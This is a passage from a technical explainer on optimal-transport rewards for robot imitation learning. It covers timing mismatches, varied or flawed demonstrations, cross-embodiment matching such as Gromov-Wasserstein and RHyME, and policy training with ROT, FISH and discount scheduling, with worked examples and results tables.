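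To test whether this finds the right part of the stride, the researchers took stretches of held-out expert demonstrations and paired each with a segment about half a gait cycle out of step. They then added seven random segments and picked the one with the lowest transport cost. The error is measured in gait cycles, so 0.5 is the worst possible.

| Body | Error of the mismatched segment | Error after adding seven others | Share of cases corrected |
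|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.15 | 46% |
| Ant | 0.48 | 0.10 | 63% |
| Humanoid | 0.50 | 0.12 | 64% |
| Muscle-driven humanoid | 0.48 | 0.10 | 72% |

The error falls by a factor of three to five, but it starts near the worst possible value. A segment chosen at random would be off by about 0.25 on average, and the reduced error is roughly half that. With 16 segments, the pool contained a well-timed one in more than 95% of cases, but choosing the segment with the lowest transport cost found one in only 57% to 87%. One reason may be that 32 steps cover about a whole gait cycle for these bodies. Two segments half a cycle apart then contain many of the same movements, and transport still ignores the order within a segment. This can't be the full explanation, because the hopper has the longest cycle and the worst results.

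FOCUS trains the policy in a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how a small change in an action would change the later states. The tests used eight demonstrations and six seeds per body. Each score is the policy's return after a fixed amount of practice, as a fraction of the expert's return.

| Version | Hopper | Ant | Humanoid | Muscle-driven humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, cosine distance | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
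| Transport, squared distance | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Step-by-step matching, squared distance | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Transport, cosine distance, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The second and third rows differ only in whether the learner's stretch can shift in time against the segment. Allowing the shift helped on all four bodies, though the uncertainty is large for the ant. The last row uses the same kind of reward as the first but not the simulator's derivatives, and it loses most of the performance on three of the four bodies. FOCUS's high scores are therefore evidence mainly for how it trains and only secondarily for how it matches.

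The number of segments also mattered less than you might expect from the gait test. With the squared distance, average scores rose as the pool grew from one segment to eight. With the cosine distance, they stayed about the same up to eight segments and were lower with 16.

Choosing the best local match is unreliable for a task with a beginning and an end. In the pause example, a learner that never moves matches the paused stretch perfectly every time. Cândido Ramos and colleagues say that their method doesn't enforce the overall order or make the learner cover every subgoal, and they tested it only on repeating movements.

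### Which timing assumption fits the task?

Some of this can be settled before any training, by scoring a few made-up attempts against the demonstration:

- **The demonstration played backwards.** If that would be a failure at the task but gets a good score, the reward needs information about order. Adding velocities to the state may be enough.
- **The first frame repeated throughout.** If standing still scores about as well as a rough success, training will probably produce a learner that stands still.
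- **The demonstration with its pauses removed, holding the last frame to fill the time.** If this scores worse than standing still, the reward depends too much on the expert's pace.

With two or more demonstrations, aligning them with DTW and plotting the path also shows how their timing differs. DTW is a poor reward, but it is useful for this measurement because no policy is being trained to maximize it. A path close to the diagonal means the expert's timing is consistent, so TemporalOT's mask is a reasonable choice, with a window somewhat wider than the largest deviation. A straight path with a different slope means a constant difference in speed, which a stretched mask can handle. Flat stretches and sudden bends mean pauses or bursts of speed, which can be handled by trimming the recording or using a reward that tracks progress, such as ORCA's.

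The path only compares experts with each other, and an untrained robot may be much slower than any of them. A robot with a lower top speed than the demonstrator will fall behind the diagonal however well it learns, so practitioners should check its speed limits before choosing a window. Simpler rules may also work. For instance, Dong and colleagues match each learner state to a segment of the demonstration without computing a transport plan.

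For steady running, plain transport on states that include velocities is a sensible default, and short segments are worth trying if a differentiable simulator is available. For assembly and other tasks in which one step makes the next possible, the reward has to depend on whether the earlier steps have happened. If it matters that the robot waits for something, the most reliable fix is to include that thing in the state, such as the water level in the cup.

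## Demonstrations that are varied, flawed or from a different body

Most of the examples so far have involved one good demonstration, recorded on a body like the learner's. In real collections of demonstrations, experts take different routes to the same goal and make mistakes. The demonstrator's body may also differ from the learner's, as when a person demonstrates a task by hand for a robot with a gripper.

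### Two experts, two routes

Suppose a robot has to drive from (0, 0) to (4, 0), with a vase at (2, 0) in the way. One expert passes the vase on the left, through (2, 1), and another passes it on the right, through (2, −1). Each demonstration has three states. There are three common ways to use both:

- **Pool the states.** Put the states of all the experts into one collection and match each attempt against it.
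- **Keep the best score.** As in OTR, use the rewards from whichever demonstration the attempt matches best.
- **Average the experts.** Compute a Wasserstein barycentre, which is the distribution with the smallest total squared Wasserstein distance to the demonstrations, and match the attempt against that.

The barycentre of two short demonstrations like these comes from pairing the experts' states and taking the midpoint of each pair. The midpoints are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (4, 0), so the average path goes straight into the vase, although neither expert hit it.

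The table gives the transport costs for two learners, using squared distance as the ground cost.

| Method | Copies the left-hand expert | Drives into the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the states | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Keep the best score | 0 | 0.33 |
| Average the experts | 0.33 | 0 |

Pooling the demonstrations also favours the learner that hits the vase. The pool has equal mass on both sides of the vase, so a learner that passes on the left has to move half the mass of its middle state across to the right. With plain distance instead of squared distance, the two learners tie at 0.33. A policy that went left half the time and right half the time would match the pool exactly over many attempts, but the reward compares each attempt separately with both routes.

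Keeping the best score across demonstrations gives the right answer here, but if one of ten demonstrations is a failure, a learner that copies it gets a perfect score. This method also penalizes a learner that follows one expert for the first half of a task and another for the second half, even if that works.

### What the multi-expert study tested

The main study of this question is by Sebag, Cohen and Deisenroth (2023), in *On Combining Expert Demonstrations in Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*. They compared pooling with a form of averaging called sliced multi-marginal transport. "Multi-marginal" means that it matches more than two trajectories at once. "Sliced" means that it replaces one hard matching problem in many dimensions with many easy ones on a line:

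1. Draw a random line through the state space and project every state onto it.
2. Sort each trajectory's projected values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the learner's smallest value with the average of the experts' smallest values, the learner's second smallest with the average of their second smallest, and so on.
4. Repeat for 50 lines and average the squared gaps.

Sorting finds the optimal plan on a line, so the method needs no Sinkhorn iterations. Minimising the resulting cost is equivalent to moving the learner towards the experts' sliced barycentre. Slicing doesn't solve the vase problem, because on every line the straight path is at least as close to the average as either expert's route.

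Sebag and colleagues tested the method on two small control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. Each experiment used five experts whose equipment differed from the learner's. For example, the learner's pendulum had length 1 and the experts' ranged from 0.3 to 1.7. In the experiment that varied the cart's mass, the learner's cart had mass 1 and the experts' ranged from 0.001 to 8. For the comparison, they joined the five demonstrations and drew a sample as long as one demonstration.

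Each of the four experiments was run ten times. The averaging method had a higher mean task reward than pooling throughout training in all four, and its results varied less. The paper attributes this to the noisy demonstration that pooling and sampling produce when the experts differ.

The result supports averaging rather than pooling when all the experts do roughly the same thing, as they do when balancing a pole. The tasks contained nothing like a vase. The study didn't test keeping the best score or learning from a single expert, so it doesn't show whether having five experts helped. Sebag and colleagues want the method tested on tasks with more dimensions.

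When demonstrations take clearly different routes, keeping the best score seems the safer default. Averaging makes more sense within a group that follows the same route with small variations. Extra demonstrations may help only a little either way, as they did for OTR, and in some comparisons with simpler rules, plain transport performs worse as demonstrations are added.

### Mistakes that the learner has to repeat

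Every expert state has to receive its full share of mass, so the learner has to cover the whole demonstration, including the expert's mistakes.

Suppose a robot has to carry a tray along a counter from (0, 0) to (3, 0). The expert visits (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 4) and (3, 0), accidentally lurching to the side at (2, 4). A learner that copies the lurch has a transport cost of 0, while one that carries the tray smoothly through (2, 0) has a cost of 1, all of it from the state where it did better than the expert.

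Demonstrated states that the learner can't reach cause a related problem. Optimal transport has to match every demonstrated state to some of the learner's states, so the learner gets a higher reward by coming as close to the unreachable ones as it can, even if this means stretching its arm to the limit in a useless pose. ORCA also has trouble with such states.

Partial transport is one remedy. It moves only a chosen amount of mass m, which is less than 1, and turns the row and column totals into upper limits:

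Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ ≤ 1/T, Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ ≤ 1/N, Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ = m

With m = ¾, the smooth learner's cost falls to 0 because the minimum-cost plan leaves the lurch unmatched. But with m = ½, a learner that stops at (1, 0) and never delivers the tray also has a cost of 0. Computing rewards from the plan creates another problem, because an unmatched learner state has no transport cost and the usual formula therefore gives it a reward of 0, the highest possible.

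A one-sided version avoids this problem. It keeps the row totals exact, so every learner state gets a score, and lets each expert state receive up to w times its normal share. Setting w = 1 gives ordinary transport, and removing the limit matches each learner state to its nearest expert state. The table shows how the tray example changes as w increases.

| w | Smooth delivery | Copies the lurch | Stops at (1, 0) |
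|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.53 |
| 4/3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| No limit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

A small relaxation removes two thirds of the penalty for smooth delivery and still favours finishing over stopping. By w = 2 the incentive to finish is gone. This fits the drop in performance that Dadashi and colleagues saw when they removed the limit. No value of w penalizes the lurch, because the cost measures only distance from the demonstration, which includes the lurch.

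### Unbalanced transport and its side effect

Unbalanced transport replaces the fixed totals with a price for missing them. Zhu and colleagues give a common form, which minimises

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ + λ₁ KL(row totals, learner's weights) + λ₂ KL(column totals, expert's weights)

Here KL is the generalised divergence, which allows the two sets of weights to have different totals. When λ₁ and λ₂ are large, the problem reduces to ordinary transport, while small values let the plan ignore states that have no close match.

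With one learner state and one expert state at distance c, the minimisation has a simple solution. Write λ for λ₁ + λ₂. The plan moves a mass of p = exp(−c/λ), and the minimum of the whole objective is λ(1 − p). With λ = 2, this gives:

| Distance c | Mass moved | Transport cost p × c | Whole objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 1.73 |
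| 10 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1.99 |

Computing rewards from the transport cost alone, as OTR does, would give a learner at distance 10 a better score than one at distance 1, so the reward has to include the penalty for unmatched mass. Even with the penalty, the reward hardly changes at large distances. Moving from 10 to 9 lowers the objective by less than 0.01, so a learner far from the demonstration gets almost no guidance, and guiding such learners was the main argument for using transport. A sensible λ therefore has to be large compared with the distances the learner covers early in training but small compared with the distance to the expert's mistakes, and such a value may not exist.

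### Where partial transport has been useful so far

The closest evidence for partial transport comes from *Rethinking Optimal Transport in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses it to choose actions rather than to compute rewards. The dataset mixes good and bad behaviour, and the policy maps each state to some of the actions the dataset contains for such states. The cost of an action comes from a critic, a network that estimates the future reward after that action. Ordinary transport would make the policy reproduce the whole mixture of actions, whereas partial transport lets it use only those the critic rates highly. The paper gives an informal proposition that the resulting policy improves on the behaviour in the data. It also warns that letting the policy leave out more actions can hurt performance when all the data come from a single expert, because there is little bad behaviour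 to exclude.

This critic can distinguish good actions from bad ones because it uses existing rewards. A reward computed from a flawed demonstration lacks that information. Partial transport would drop whatever matches poorly, which could be the expert's mistake or the hardest step of the task.

The reward-labelling methods in Zhu and colleagues' survey all use balanced transport, so it remains open whether relaxing it would improve rewards from flawed demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues argue that balanced transport is often the wrong model for real datasets, which are nearly always incomplete or of mixed quality. They also say that nobody has a principled way to set the transported mass or the penalties, and suggest basing them on measurable quantities such as how well the data cover the task. Until someone works this out, cutting visible mistakes out of the recording is probably more reliable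 than adjusting m, w or λ.

### Matching without a shared state space

If the expert is a pendulum and the learner is a cart with a pole on it, there is no sensible distance between an expert state and a learner state. The two state vectors don't even have the same length. Gromov-Wasserstein matching needs only a distance d_L between learner states and a distance d_E between expert states. It looks for the plan P that minimises

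Σ |d_L(sᵢ, sₖ) − d_E(eⱼ, eₗ)|² Pᵢⱼ Pₖₗ

where the sum runs over all pairs of learner states (i, k) and all pairs of expert states (j, l). If the plan matches sᵢ with eⱼ and sₖ with eₗ, the two learner states should be as far apart as the two expert states. The row and column totals stay the same as in ordinary transport.

Suppose the expert visits 0, 1 and 3 on a line. A learner that visits (5, 0), (5, 1) and (5, 3) in a plane has a cost of zero, because the distances between its states match the expert's. A learner that visits 0, 1 and 2 has a cost of 4/9. Summing the terms for a fixed i gives that state's share of the cost, which is 1/9 for each of the first two states and 2/9 for the last, where the learner stopped short.

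Even this small example has more than one optimal plan. The positions 0, 1 and 2 are symmetric, so the reversed plan, which matches the learner's 2 with the expert's 0, also has a transport cost of 4/9. The solver may return either plan, and the reversed one gives the largest penalty to the learner's first state.

The matching also takes a lot of computation. For two trajectories of 200 states, the sum has 1.6 billion terms. Solvers have shortcuts for computing it, but they can still return a plan that isn't the best one.

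### When Gromov-Wasserstein imitation recovers the right behaviour

*Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger et al., 2021) turned this matching into a reward. Its method, Gromov-Wasserstein Imitation Learning (GWIL), compares the state-action pairs that the expert and the learner visit. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains on each pair's share of the cost.

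"Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport" proves that if the expert is optimal, a policy that minimises the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to it matches an optimal policy for the learner, up to a one-to-one mapping that preserves every distance (an isometry). The proof requires an isometry between the expert's states and the learner's states, and another between their actions. The task rewards, the effects of actions and the starting states must also correspond under these mappings.

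A policy can be isometric to an optimal policy without being optimal. Suppose an agent starts at the bottom of the stem of a T-shaped maze, and the expert walks up the stem, turns left and reaches the goal at the end of the left arm. The cost compares only distances within each space, and a learner that turns right at the junction visits states with exactly the same distances between them. Its cost is therefore also zero, even though it ends up at the wrong end of the maze.

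The first experiment used a maze and its mirror image. Reflection preserves distances, so the theorem applies, and the walls ensure that no wrong route has the same distances between its points as the demonstration. The learner found an optimal route through the reflected maze from a single demonstration in the original.

In the other experiments, the demonstrator and the learner had different bodies. A cart with a pole learned from a pendulum's demonstration to swing the pole up and balance it, although the two systems' state spaces differ in size. A two-legged walker then learned from a running cheetah, and it moved either forwards or backwards depending on the random seed. The transfer of a running style between such different bodies is striking, but the runs in which the walker moved backwards failed at the task.

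Adding velocities to the state penalizes backward movement in ordinary transport but not in Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which compares velocities only with other velocities in the same trajectory. If every velocity changes sign, the differences between them keep the same size, so the cost stays the same.

A few known correspondences could break such ties. For example, an engineer could specify that the expert's goal state corresponds to the learner's. Zhu and colleagues describe a form of transport that uses such partial correspondences. An occasional reward for success at the task could also break the ties. Differences in scale require a separate correction, because in a maze twice as large, every distance doubles and a perfect imitation no longer has zero cost unless someone rescales the distances first.

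Zhu and colleagues recommend using Gromov-Wasserstein matching only when no sensible distance between the two spaces exists. If an encoder or a set of shared measurements can put both bodies in one space, ordinary transport is simpler and usually more stable. The choice of distance matters just as much with Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which requires two distances, one for each space.

### Matching human clips to robot clips

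When the demonstrations are human videos, an encoder can map images of a hand and images of a gripper into one vector space. This works best if the person moves like the robot. People tend to move faster, use both hands and do two things at once, and the encoder then places their images far from the robot's images of the same task.

Kedia, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Imitation under Mismatched Execution*, deal with this by comparing short sequences instead of single images. Their system, RHyME, is not a reward method. It uses transport to build training data for a policy that watches a human video and then carries out the same tasks:

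1. Start with robot recordings that include actions, and a separate collection of short human clips that nobody has paired with them.
2. Cut each robot video into short segments.
3. For each segment, find the human clip with the lowest transport cost, using cosine distance between image vectors.
4. Join these clips into an artificial human video of the whole robot recording.
5. Train the policy to produce the robot's actions when it sees either the robot video or the artificial human one.

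Joining the clips in the robot's order preserves the order of the tasks, though not the order of images within a segment.

The researchers tested RHyME in a simulated kitchen with seven tasks, such as moving a kettle and switching on a light. The demonstrator was a sphere instead of a robot arm. In the hardest version, it did two tasks at the same time, as a person with two hands might. Over 100 trials, the robot completed 53% of the demonstrated tasks with RHyME and 1% with XSkill, an earlier method that trains only on robot videos and relies on the encoder to make human videos look similar to them.

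They also replaced transport with a method that matches each robot image to the nearest image in the human clip, then checks whether that human image's nearest match is the same robot image. This did worse than transport in all three versions of the kitchen. If a human image shows someone moving the kettle while reaching for the light, no single image matches it in a robot video that shows one task after the other. A transport plan can split the human image's mass between robot images of the two tasks.

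On a real robot arm with four tasks, RHyME and XSkill did about equally well on combinations of tasks that were in the robot's training data. On ten human videos with new combinations of three tasks each, RHyME completed 67% of the tasks and XSkill 33%, a gap of ten tasks out of 30. Most of this gap seems to come from the light switch. XSkill never attempted it, and its encoder placed the human and robot images of that task far apart, whereas Kedia and colleagues report that RHyME completed it nine times out of ten. This is good evidence that comparing sequences can let a robot complete a task on which the encoder fails, but weaker evidence of a general advantage on real robots.

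RHyME still needs robot recordings of the individual tasks and of the transitions between them. Kedia and colleagues chose this approach partly because methods that extract a reward from human video must then train a robot by reinforcement learning, which is difficult for complex tasks. The same transport cost could in principle score a robot's attempts, but their experiments don't test that.

### From matching bodies to tracking objects

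More recent systems also use transport across bodies for purposes other than reward. *AtomEgo* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains large robot models on about 2,659 hours of robot recordings and first-person human video. One optional variant uses transport to match moments in a human recording to moments in a robot recording, based on the paths of the hand and the gripper. Training then encourages the model to represent matched moments similarly. The matching applies only to about 20 hours of recordings in which people and robots did the same tasks.

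Another method from Wu and colleagues does not use optimal transport. It describes the motion of both the human hand and the robot's gripper as changes from their current position and orientation. The model trains first on human video, then on the matched recordings in this shared description, and finally on robot data. Wu and colleagues conclude that more human data helps only to the extent that it is well aligned with the robot data.

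For rewards, a popular alternative is to ignore the body and track the object. A mug moves from the table to the shelf in much the same way whether a hand or a gripper carries it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GENFLOWRL*, follow a set of points on the object through the video. They summarise the points' motion at each step by how far their centre has moved since the first image and by a measure of how much they have rotated. A generative model trained on videos of different bodies predicts what this motion should look like for a new task. The reward is

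R = 1 − clip(‖robot's object motion − predicted object motion‖² / C, 0, 1)

where C sets how much error to tolerate and "clip" keeps the fraction between 0 and 1.

The formula doesn't use a transport plan. It compares the two motions at the same time step, so it assumes that the robot moves the object at the predicted pace, the same assumption that caused trouble with mistimed demonstrations. The rotation measure is proportional to the sine of the angle turned, so at any single step, an object that has turned upside down in the image gets the same value as one that hasn't turned.

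Object motion also gives no guidance until the robot touches the object. Yu and colleagues therefore add a reward of up to 0.25 for bringing the gripper to the object, and a reward of 1 for completing the task. Between reaching the object and completing the task, the robot gets 0.25 plus 0.75 × R. They report faster learning and better final performance than flow-based imitation and video-guided reinforcement learning on ten simulated manipulation tasks. But the method needs the object's location and a signal that the task is complete, so it doesn't learn from demonstrations alone.

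Object positions mean the same thing whether a person or a robot moves the objects, so they can also serve as the state in an ordinary transport reward, with a mask or a progress tracker to handle timing. For moving blocks and mugs, this is probably a better first attempt than Gromov-Wasserstein matching. But tracking only the objects discards how the demonstrator moved, so it is unsuitable when the robot should learn that motion, as in wiping a delicate surface gently.

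## Training a policy on the reward

A reward can rank finished attempts correctly and still fail to train a good policy. Most of the methods below use an actor-critic algorithm, which trains two networks together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward that the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. At each update, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate towards a target

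y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. The actor then shifts towards actions with a higher Q. To get more out of each attempt, many algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it.

The critic's training target includes its own estimate, so the target moves as the critic learns. If the reward for the same step also changes, the critic's estimates are even harder to stabilize.

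### Do transport rewards shift during training?

Haldar and colleagues chose transport for their 2022 robot method because adversarial rewards are "highly non-stationary", meaning they change during training. Two years later, *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* listed non-stationarity as a weakness of the transport reward too.

Rewards can change during training in two ways. An adversarial method retrains its classifier alongside the policy, so the same recording would get different rewards if you scored it again after another hour of training. A transport method with a fixed ground cost always gives the same recording the same rewards. However, the reward for one state depends on the rest of the recording, so a state's typical reward changes when the policy starts behaving differently after reaching that state.

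Suppose the expert visits 0, 1, 2, and two attempts both begin with 0, 1. One goes on to 2 and gets a reward of 0 at every step. The other stays at 1, for a total cost of ⅓, which a lightly smoothed plan splits evenly between the two visits to 1. Arriving at 1 therefore earns 0 in one attempt and −⅙ in the other, although the agent had done the same thing up to that point. On average, arriving at 1 earns −1/12 if the policy goes on to 2 half the time, and 0 once it always does.

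Some transport methods change the scoring rule during training. SIL learns its ground cost, and WAIL keeps updating its critic. Even when the distance function is fixed, rewards computed from image vectors shift if the encoder trains along with the policy. Haldar and colleagues reduce this problem by computing rewards with a separate copy of the encoder, which they refresh every 20,000 steps.

### What this does to the critic

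*Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) analyses the adversarial case, where the reward is learned alongside the policy. The critic's target has "two moving pieces", the critic's own estimates and the learned reward. Changes in the reward add to the variance of the value estimates and can worsen the critic's tendency to overestimate. The usual methods for stabilising a critic assume a fixed reward, so they don't remove this variance.

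With a fixed transport rule, the critic has to average over the different rewards that the same step earned in different attempts. Some of the penalty can also go to the wrong decision. Suppose each action earns the reward of the state it leads to. For an agent at state 1, moving to state 2 earns 0 and staying earns −⅙, but staying raises the whole attempt's transport cost by ⅓. The remaining ⅙ goes to the previous step, and the critic's comparison of the two actions leaves it out because it counts only future rewards. The estimated difference between the actions is therefore half the true difference. The ranking is still right here, but it isn't guaranteed to be right in general.

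It is unclear how much this hurts in practice. Fu and colleagues suggest it could make training less stable, but they don't test this separately. Their own TemporalOT reward also depends on the whole trajectory, and it still beat the better of two plain-transport settings on eight of nine tasks.

The size of the reward also affects training. Cândido Ramos and colleagues, whose FOCUS method trains on short differentiable rollouts, note that raw transport costs can produce very large targets early in training. Close to the expert, the rewards cluster near zero, and the critic has trouble telling them apart. Rescaling helps, but it can change which of two attempts gets the higher total reward, as the squashing in OTR does.

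### Reusing old attempts

Haldar and colleagues compute the transport rewards when an attempt ends and store them in the replay buffer. With an adversarial reward, stored values go out of date whenever the classifier changes, so the algorithm must rescore old steps. Stored transport rewards stay correct for the attempts they were computed from, but those attempts came from an older policy. In the example, if half of the stored attempts stayed at 1, the critic keeps learning an average of −1/12 for arriving there, even after the policy no longer stays.

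A result by Chang and colleagues, reported by Zhu and colleagues, partly justifies reusing stored rewards. It assumes that the policy keeps getting closer to the expert. If so, the stored rewards give an upper bound on the current policy's transport cost, so optimizing them still moves the policy toward the expert. This is a strong assumption, because policies often get worse before they get better.

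Offline learning avoids the drift because both the dataset and its labels are fixed. The choice of offline algorithm also affects the result.

### ROT: start from a clone and stay near it

A transport reward can give a bad attempt a low score, but the agent still has to find a better attempt. Starting from a cloned policy should avoid much of that search. However, the critic starts out random, so its first estimates are meaningless, and an actor trained on them quickly loses what it learned from the demonstration.

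Haldar and colleagues' method, Regularized Optimal Transport (ROT), keeps cloning while it trains on the transport reward. After an initial phase of pure cloning, the actor maximises

(1 − λ) × average Q(s, π(s)) − αλ × average ‖a_E − π(s_E)‖²

The first average is over states in the replay buffer. The second is over the expert's states s_E and actions a_E, so it measures how far the policy has moved from the demonstrated actions. The constant α is 0.03.

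ROT adapts the weight λ during training. It keeps a frozen copy of the cloned policy and uses the critic to compare the two policies' actions in a batch of stored states. λ is the fraction of states in which the critic assigns the clone's action a higher value. If this happens in 192 of 256 states, λ is 0.75, so the Q term gets a weight of 0.25 and the cloning term about 0.02. As the policy improves on the clone, λ falls and the transport reward has more influence on training.

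This weight depends on the same untrained critic that caused the problem. As written, the formula gives λ = 0 at the first update, when the two policies are identical. But in the experiments, the adaptive weight did about as well as a carefully tuned schedule, and sometimes better, without the tuning.

### How well ROT worked

Haldar and colleagues tested ROT on the 14 real-arm tasks from their cloning test, with the same single demonstration per task and an hour of practice, about 6,000 steps. The tasks included hanging a mug, stacking cups and pouring almonds. The arm's starting position varied but the goal stayed in place. The average success rates were:

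| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Cloning only | 36.1% |
| ROT with an adversarial reward instead of transport | 14.6% |
| ROT | 90.1% |

The adversarial version had the same pretraining and the same adaptive weight, so this is a fairly direct comparison of the two rewards. After an hour of practice, it was worse than the cloned policy it started from. An hour is very little time to train both a classifier and a policy, so the gap might shrink with more practice. If the encoder was still refreshed every 20,000 steps, an hour was also too short to reach the first refresh, so the encoder used to compute ROT's rewards never changed during these runs.

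ROT did much worse on pressing a switch and on the hardest peg task than on the other tasks. The camera image does not clearly show whether the switch has moved, or whether the peg is in the box or behind it.

In simulation, ROT learned from images on 20 tasks, with between one and 50 demonstrations each. The paper reports that it reached 90% of expert performance 7.8 times faster on average than the best earlier method. Two tasks, with speed-ups of 35 and 50 times, account for over half of that average, and the median speed-up is about 3.7 times. On one pushing task the adversarial method was almost twice as fast as ROT, and on two tasks no method reached 90% in the time allowed.

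The earlier methods also started without a cloned policy. When Haldar and colleagues tested the parts of ROT separately, pretraining alone made little difference, and the cloning term alone helped somewhat. They concluded that fast learning needs both pretraining and the cloning term.

Fu and colleagues got more from pretraining alone. On the door-opening task, they pretrained the policy by cloning the expert's actions, then trained it with TemporalOT and no cloning term. The success rate fell from 10.8% to 6.8% at first, but reached 55.4% after 100,000 steps, compared with 16.6% without pretraining. After a million steps, the gap had narrowed to 82.0% against 78.4%. So pretraining by cloning can speed up learning without ROT's cloning term, at least on this task.

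### FISH: correct a fixed policy

ROT protects the cloned policy by pulling the learner back towards it. Haldar, Pari and colleagues (2023), in *Teach a Robot to FISH*, protect it by never changing it. Their method, FISH, keeps a fixed base policy and trains a second, "residual" policy that adds a correction to each action:

action = base action + correction

On some robots, the base policy replays the expert's recorded actions in order. On others, it finds the demonstration images most similar to the current one and averages the actions the expert took there. If the object has moved, the base policy reaches for the wrong place, and the residual policy has to learn the correction. The reward measures how closely camera images of the attempt match those of the demonstration under optimal transport.

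The researchers tested FISH on nine tasks with three robots, using one to three recorded demonstrations per task, totaling a minute or less, and at most 20 minutes of practice. The position of the object or the robot varied between attempts. The table gives average success rates for each robot over its three tasks.

| Robot | Base policy alone | ROT | FISH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot (doors, drawers, light switch) | 20% | 20% | 100% |
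| Four-fingered hand (cube, bottle cap, dollar bill) | 10% | 0% | 93% |
| Arm (peg, bagel, key) | 30% | 53% | 87% |

Across the nine tasks, FISH averaged a 93% success rate and ROT 24%. Each task had only five trials on the mobile robot and ten on the other robots, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

ROT's score is far below the 90% in its own paper partly because the test was harder. ROT had 20 minutes instead of an hour, and the objects moved. Engineers also helped FISH by choosing which parts of the action it would correct. For flipping a bagel, it corrected only the vertical movement of the spatula, while ROT explored with all 16 joints of the hand, which made the fingers collide. FISH reportedly still beat the other methods without this guidance, but learned more slowly.

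### What FISH depends on

The researchers varied FISH's design on two tasks, with ten trials each:

| Version | Bagel flipping | Picking up a dollar bill |
|---|---|---|
| FISH | 90% | 80% |
| No base policy | 0% | 0% |
| Base policy replays the demonstration | 10% | 80% |
| Base policy copies the nearest images' actions | 90% | 0% |
| Encoder keeps training | 90% | 0% |
| Residual policy can't see the base action | 60% | 10% |
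| ROT's adaptive weight added | 40% | 40% |

Without a base policy, the robot learned nothing useful from the transport reward in 20 minutes. The right base policy depends on the task, and the wrong one can reduce success to zero.

When the encoder kept training, the hand never picked up the bill, which supports the concern about shifting rewards. But continuing to train the encoder made no difference on bagel flipping, so a changing encoder doesn't always ruin policy training.

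Adding ROT's adaptive weight, which here pulls the corrections to the fixed base policy towards zero, cut success by half or more. Since that policy can't be forgotten, the pull mainly keeps the corrections too small to help. The weight was meant to prevent early drops in performance. Success at bagel flipping did fall to zero early in training, while the corrections were still random, but the robot recovered without the weight.

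The choice of image encoder also mattered. Policies using ready-made encoders trained on large image or video collections scored between 0% and 30%, compared with 80% to 90% for those using an encoder trained on the demonstrations. The encoder also supplies the policies' inputs, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect on the reward.

FISH worked with some new objects, but it couldn't flip a soft flatbread or pick up a thick wallet. Like ROT, it assumes that the demonstrator is an expert, and it performs poorly when the task depends on a tiny detail, such as a keyhole.

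The ROT and FISH results date from 2022 and 2023, and their baselines are from the same period. Robot models trained on thousands of hours of recordings may now provide much better starting policies than a minute of data can. The choice of starting policy would then need less care, although a randomly initialized critic could still make a good one worse.

### Later work on real robots

The tactile hand from *See to Touch* learns corrections the same way FISH does, with up to 30 minutes of practice. Its policy uses both touch sensors and a camera, but its reward uses only the camera. When Guzey and colleagues included touch in the reward, the hand learned to pinch its fingers together, which activated the sensors without moving the object. Policies trained on the camera-only reward succeeded about twice as often.

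*ARMADA* (2025) uses optimal transport to detect failures while a robot is working, by comparing its behaviour with expert demonstrations. This check is part of a system in which people share control. No policy is trained to maximise the transport score, so the problems with critics and stored rewards don't arise.

### When later rewards spoil the early steps

In some tasks, later steps only make sense if earlier ones have succeeded. Liu, Dong and colleagues call this progress dependency in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (2023). Their example is a simulated arm that has to pick up a basketball and put it in a basket. The arm quickly learned to grasp the ball when they trained it on only the first part of the demonstration, but when they used the whole demonstration, it swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved its empty gripper to the basket.

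The arm sometimes lifted the ball during training, but it usually dropped the ball or failed to carry it to the basket, so the rest of the attempt looked unlike the demonstration. Sweeping the ball away gave lower rewards at the start and higher ones later.

The discount factor determines which of the two has the lower total cost. In a made-up example, an attempt lasts 100 steps and the grasp takes the first 20. The table gives the cost per step and the discounted total, where lower is better.

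| Attempt | Steps 1–20 | Steps 21–100 | Total, γ = 0.99 | Total, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps the ball away | 0.4 | 0.1 | 11.8 | 3.6 |
| Lifts the ball, then drops it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 19.9 | 1.4 |

With γ = 0.99, the agent learns to avoid lifting the ball, so it hardly ever practises what comes after the lift, whereas with γ = 0.9 it learns to lift the ball. The switch happens at a γ between 0.96 and 0.97.

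A transport reward gives partial credit for the arm's path even when the gripper isn't holding the ball. A hand-written reward would normally avoid this problem by giving credit for movement towards the basket only when the gripper holds the ball.

### Automatic discount scheduling

A low discount factor helps the agent learn the early steps, but it makes the agent neglect the later ones. Automatic Discount Scheduling (ADS), a method from Liu and colleagues, therefore starts with a low discount factor and raises it as the agent learns more of the demonstration. It leaves the transport reward unchanged.

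ADS tracks k, the number of steps that the agent can already follow:

1. For each image in the agent's attempt, find the most similar image in a demonstration and note its position. This might give 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7.
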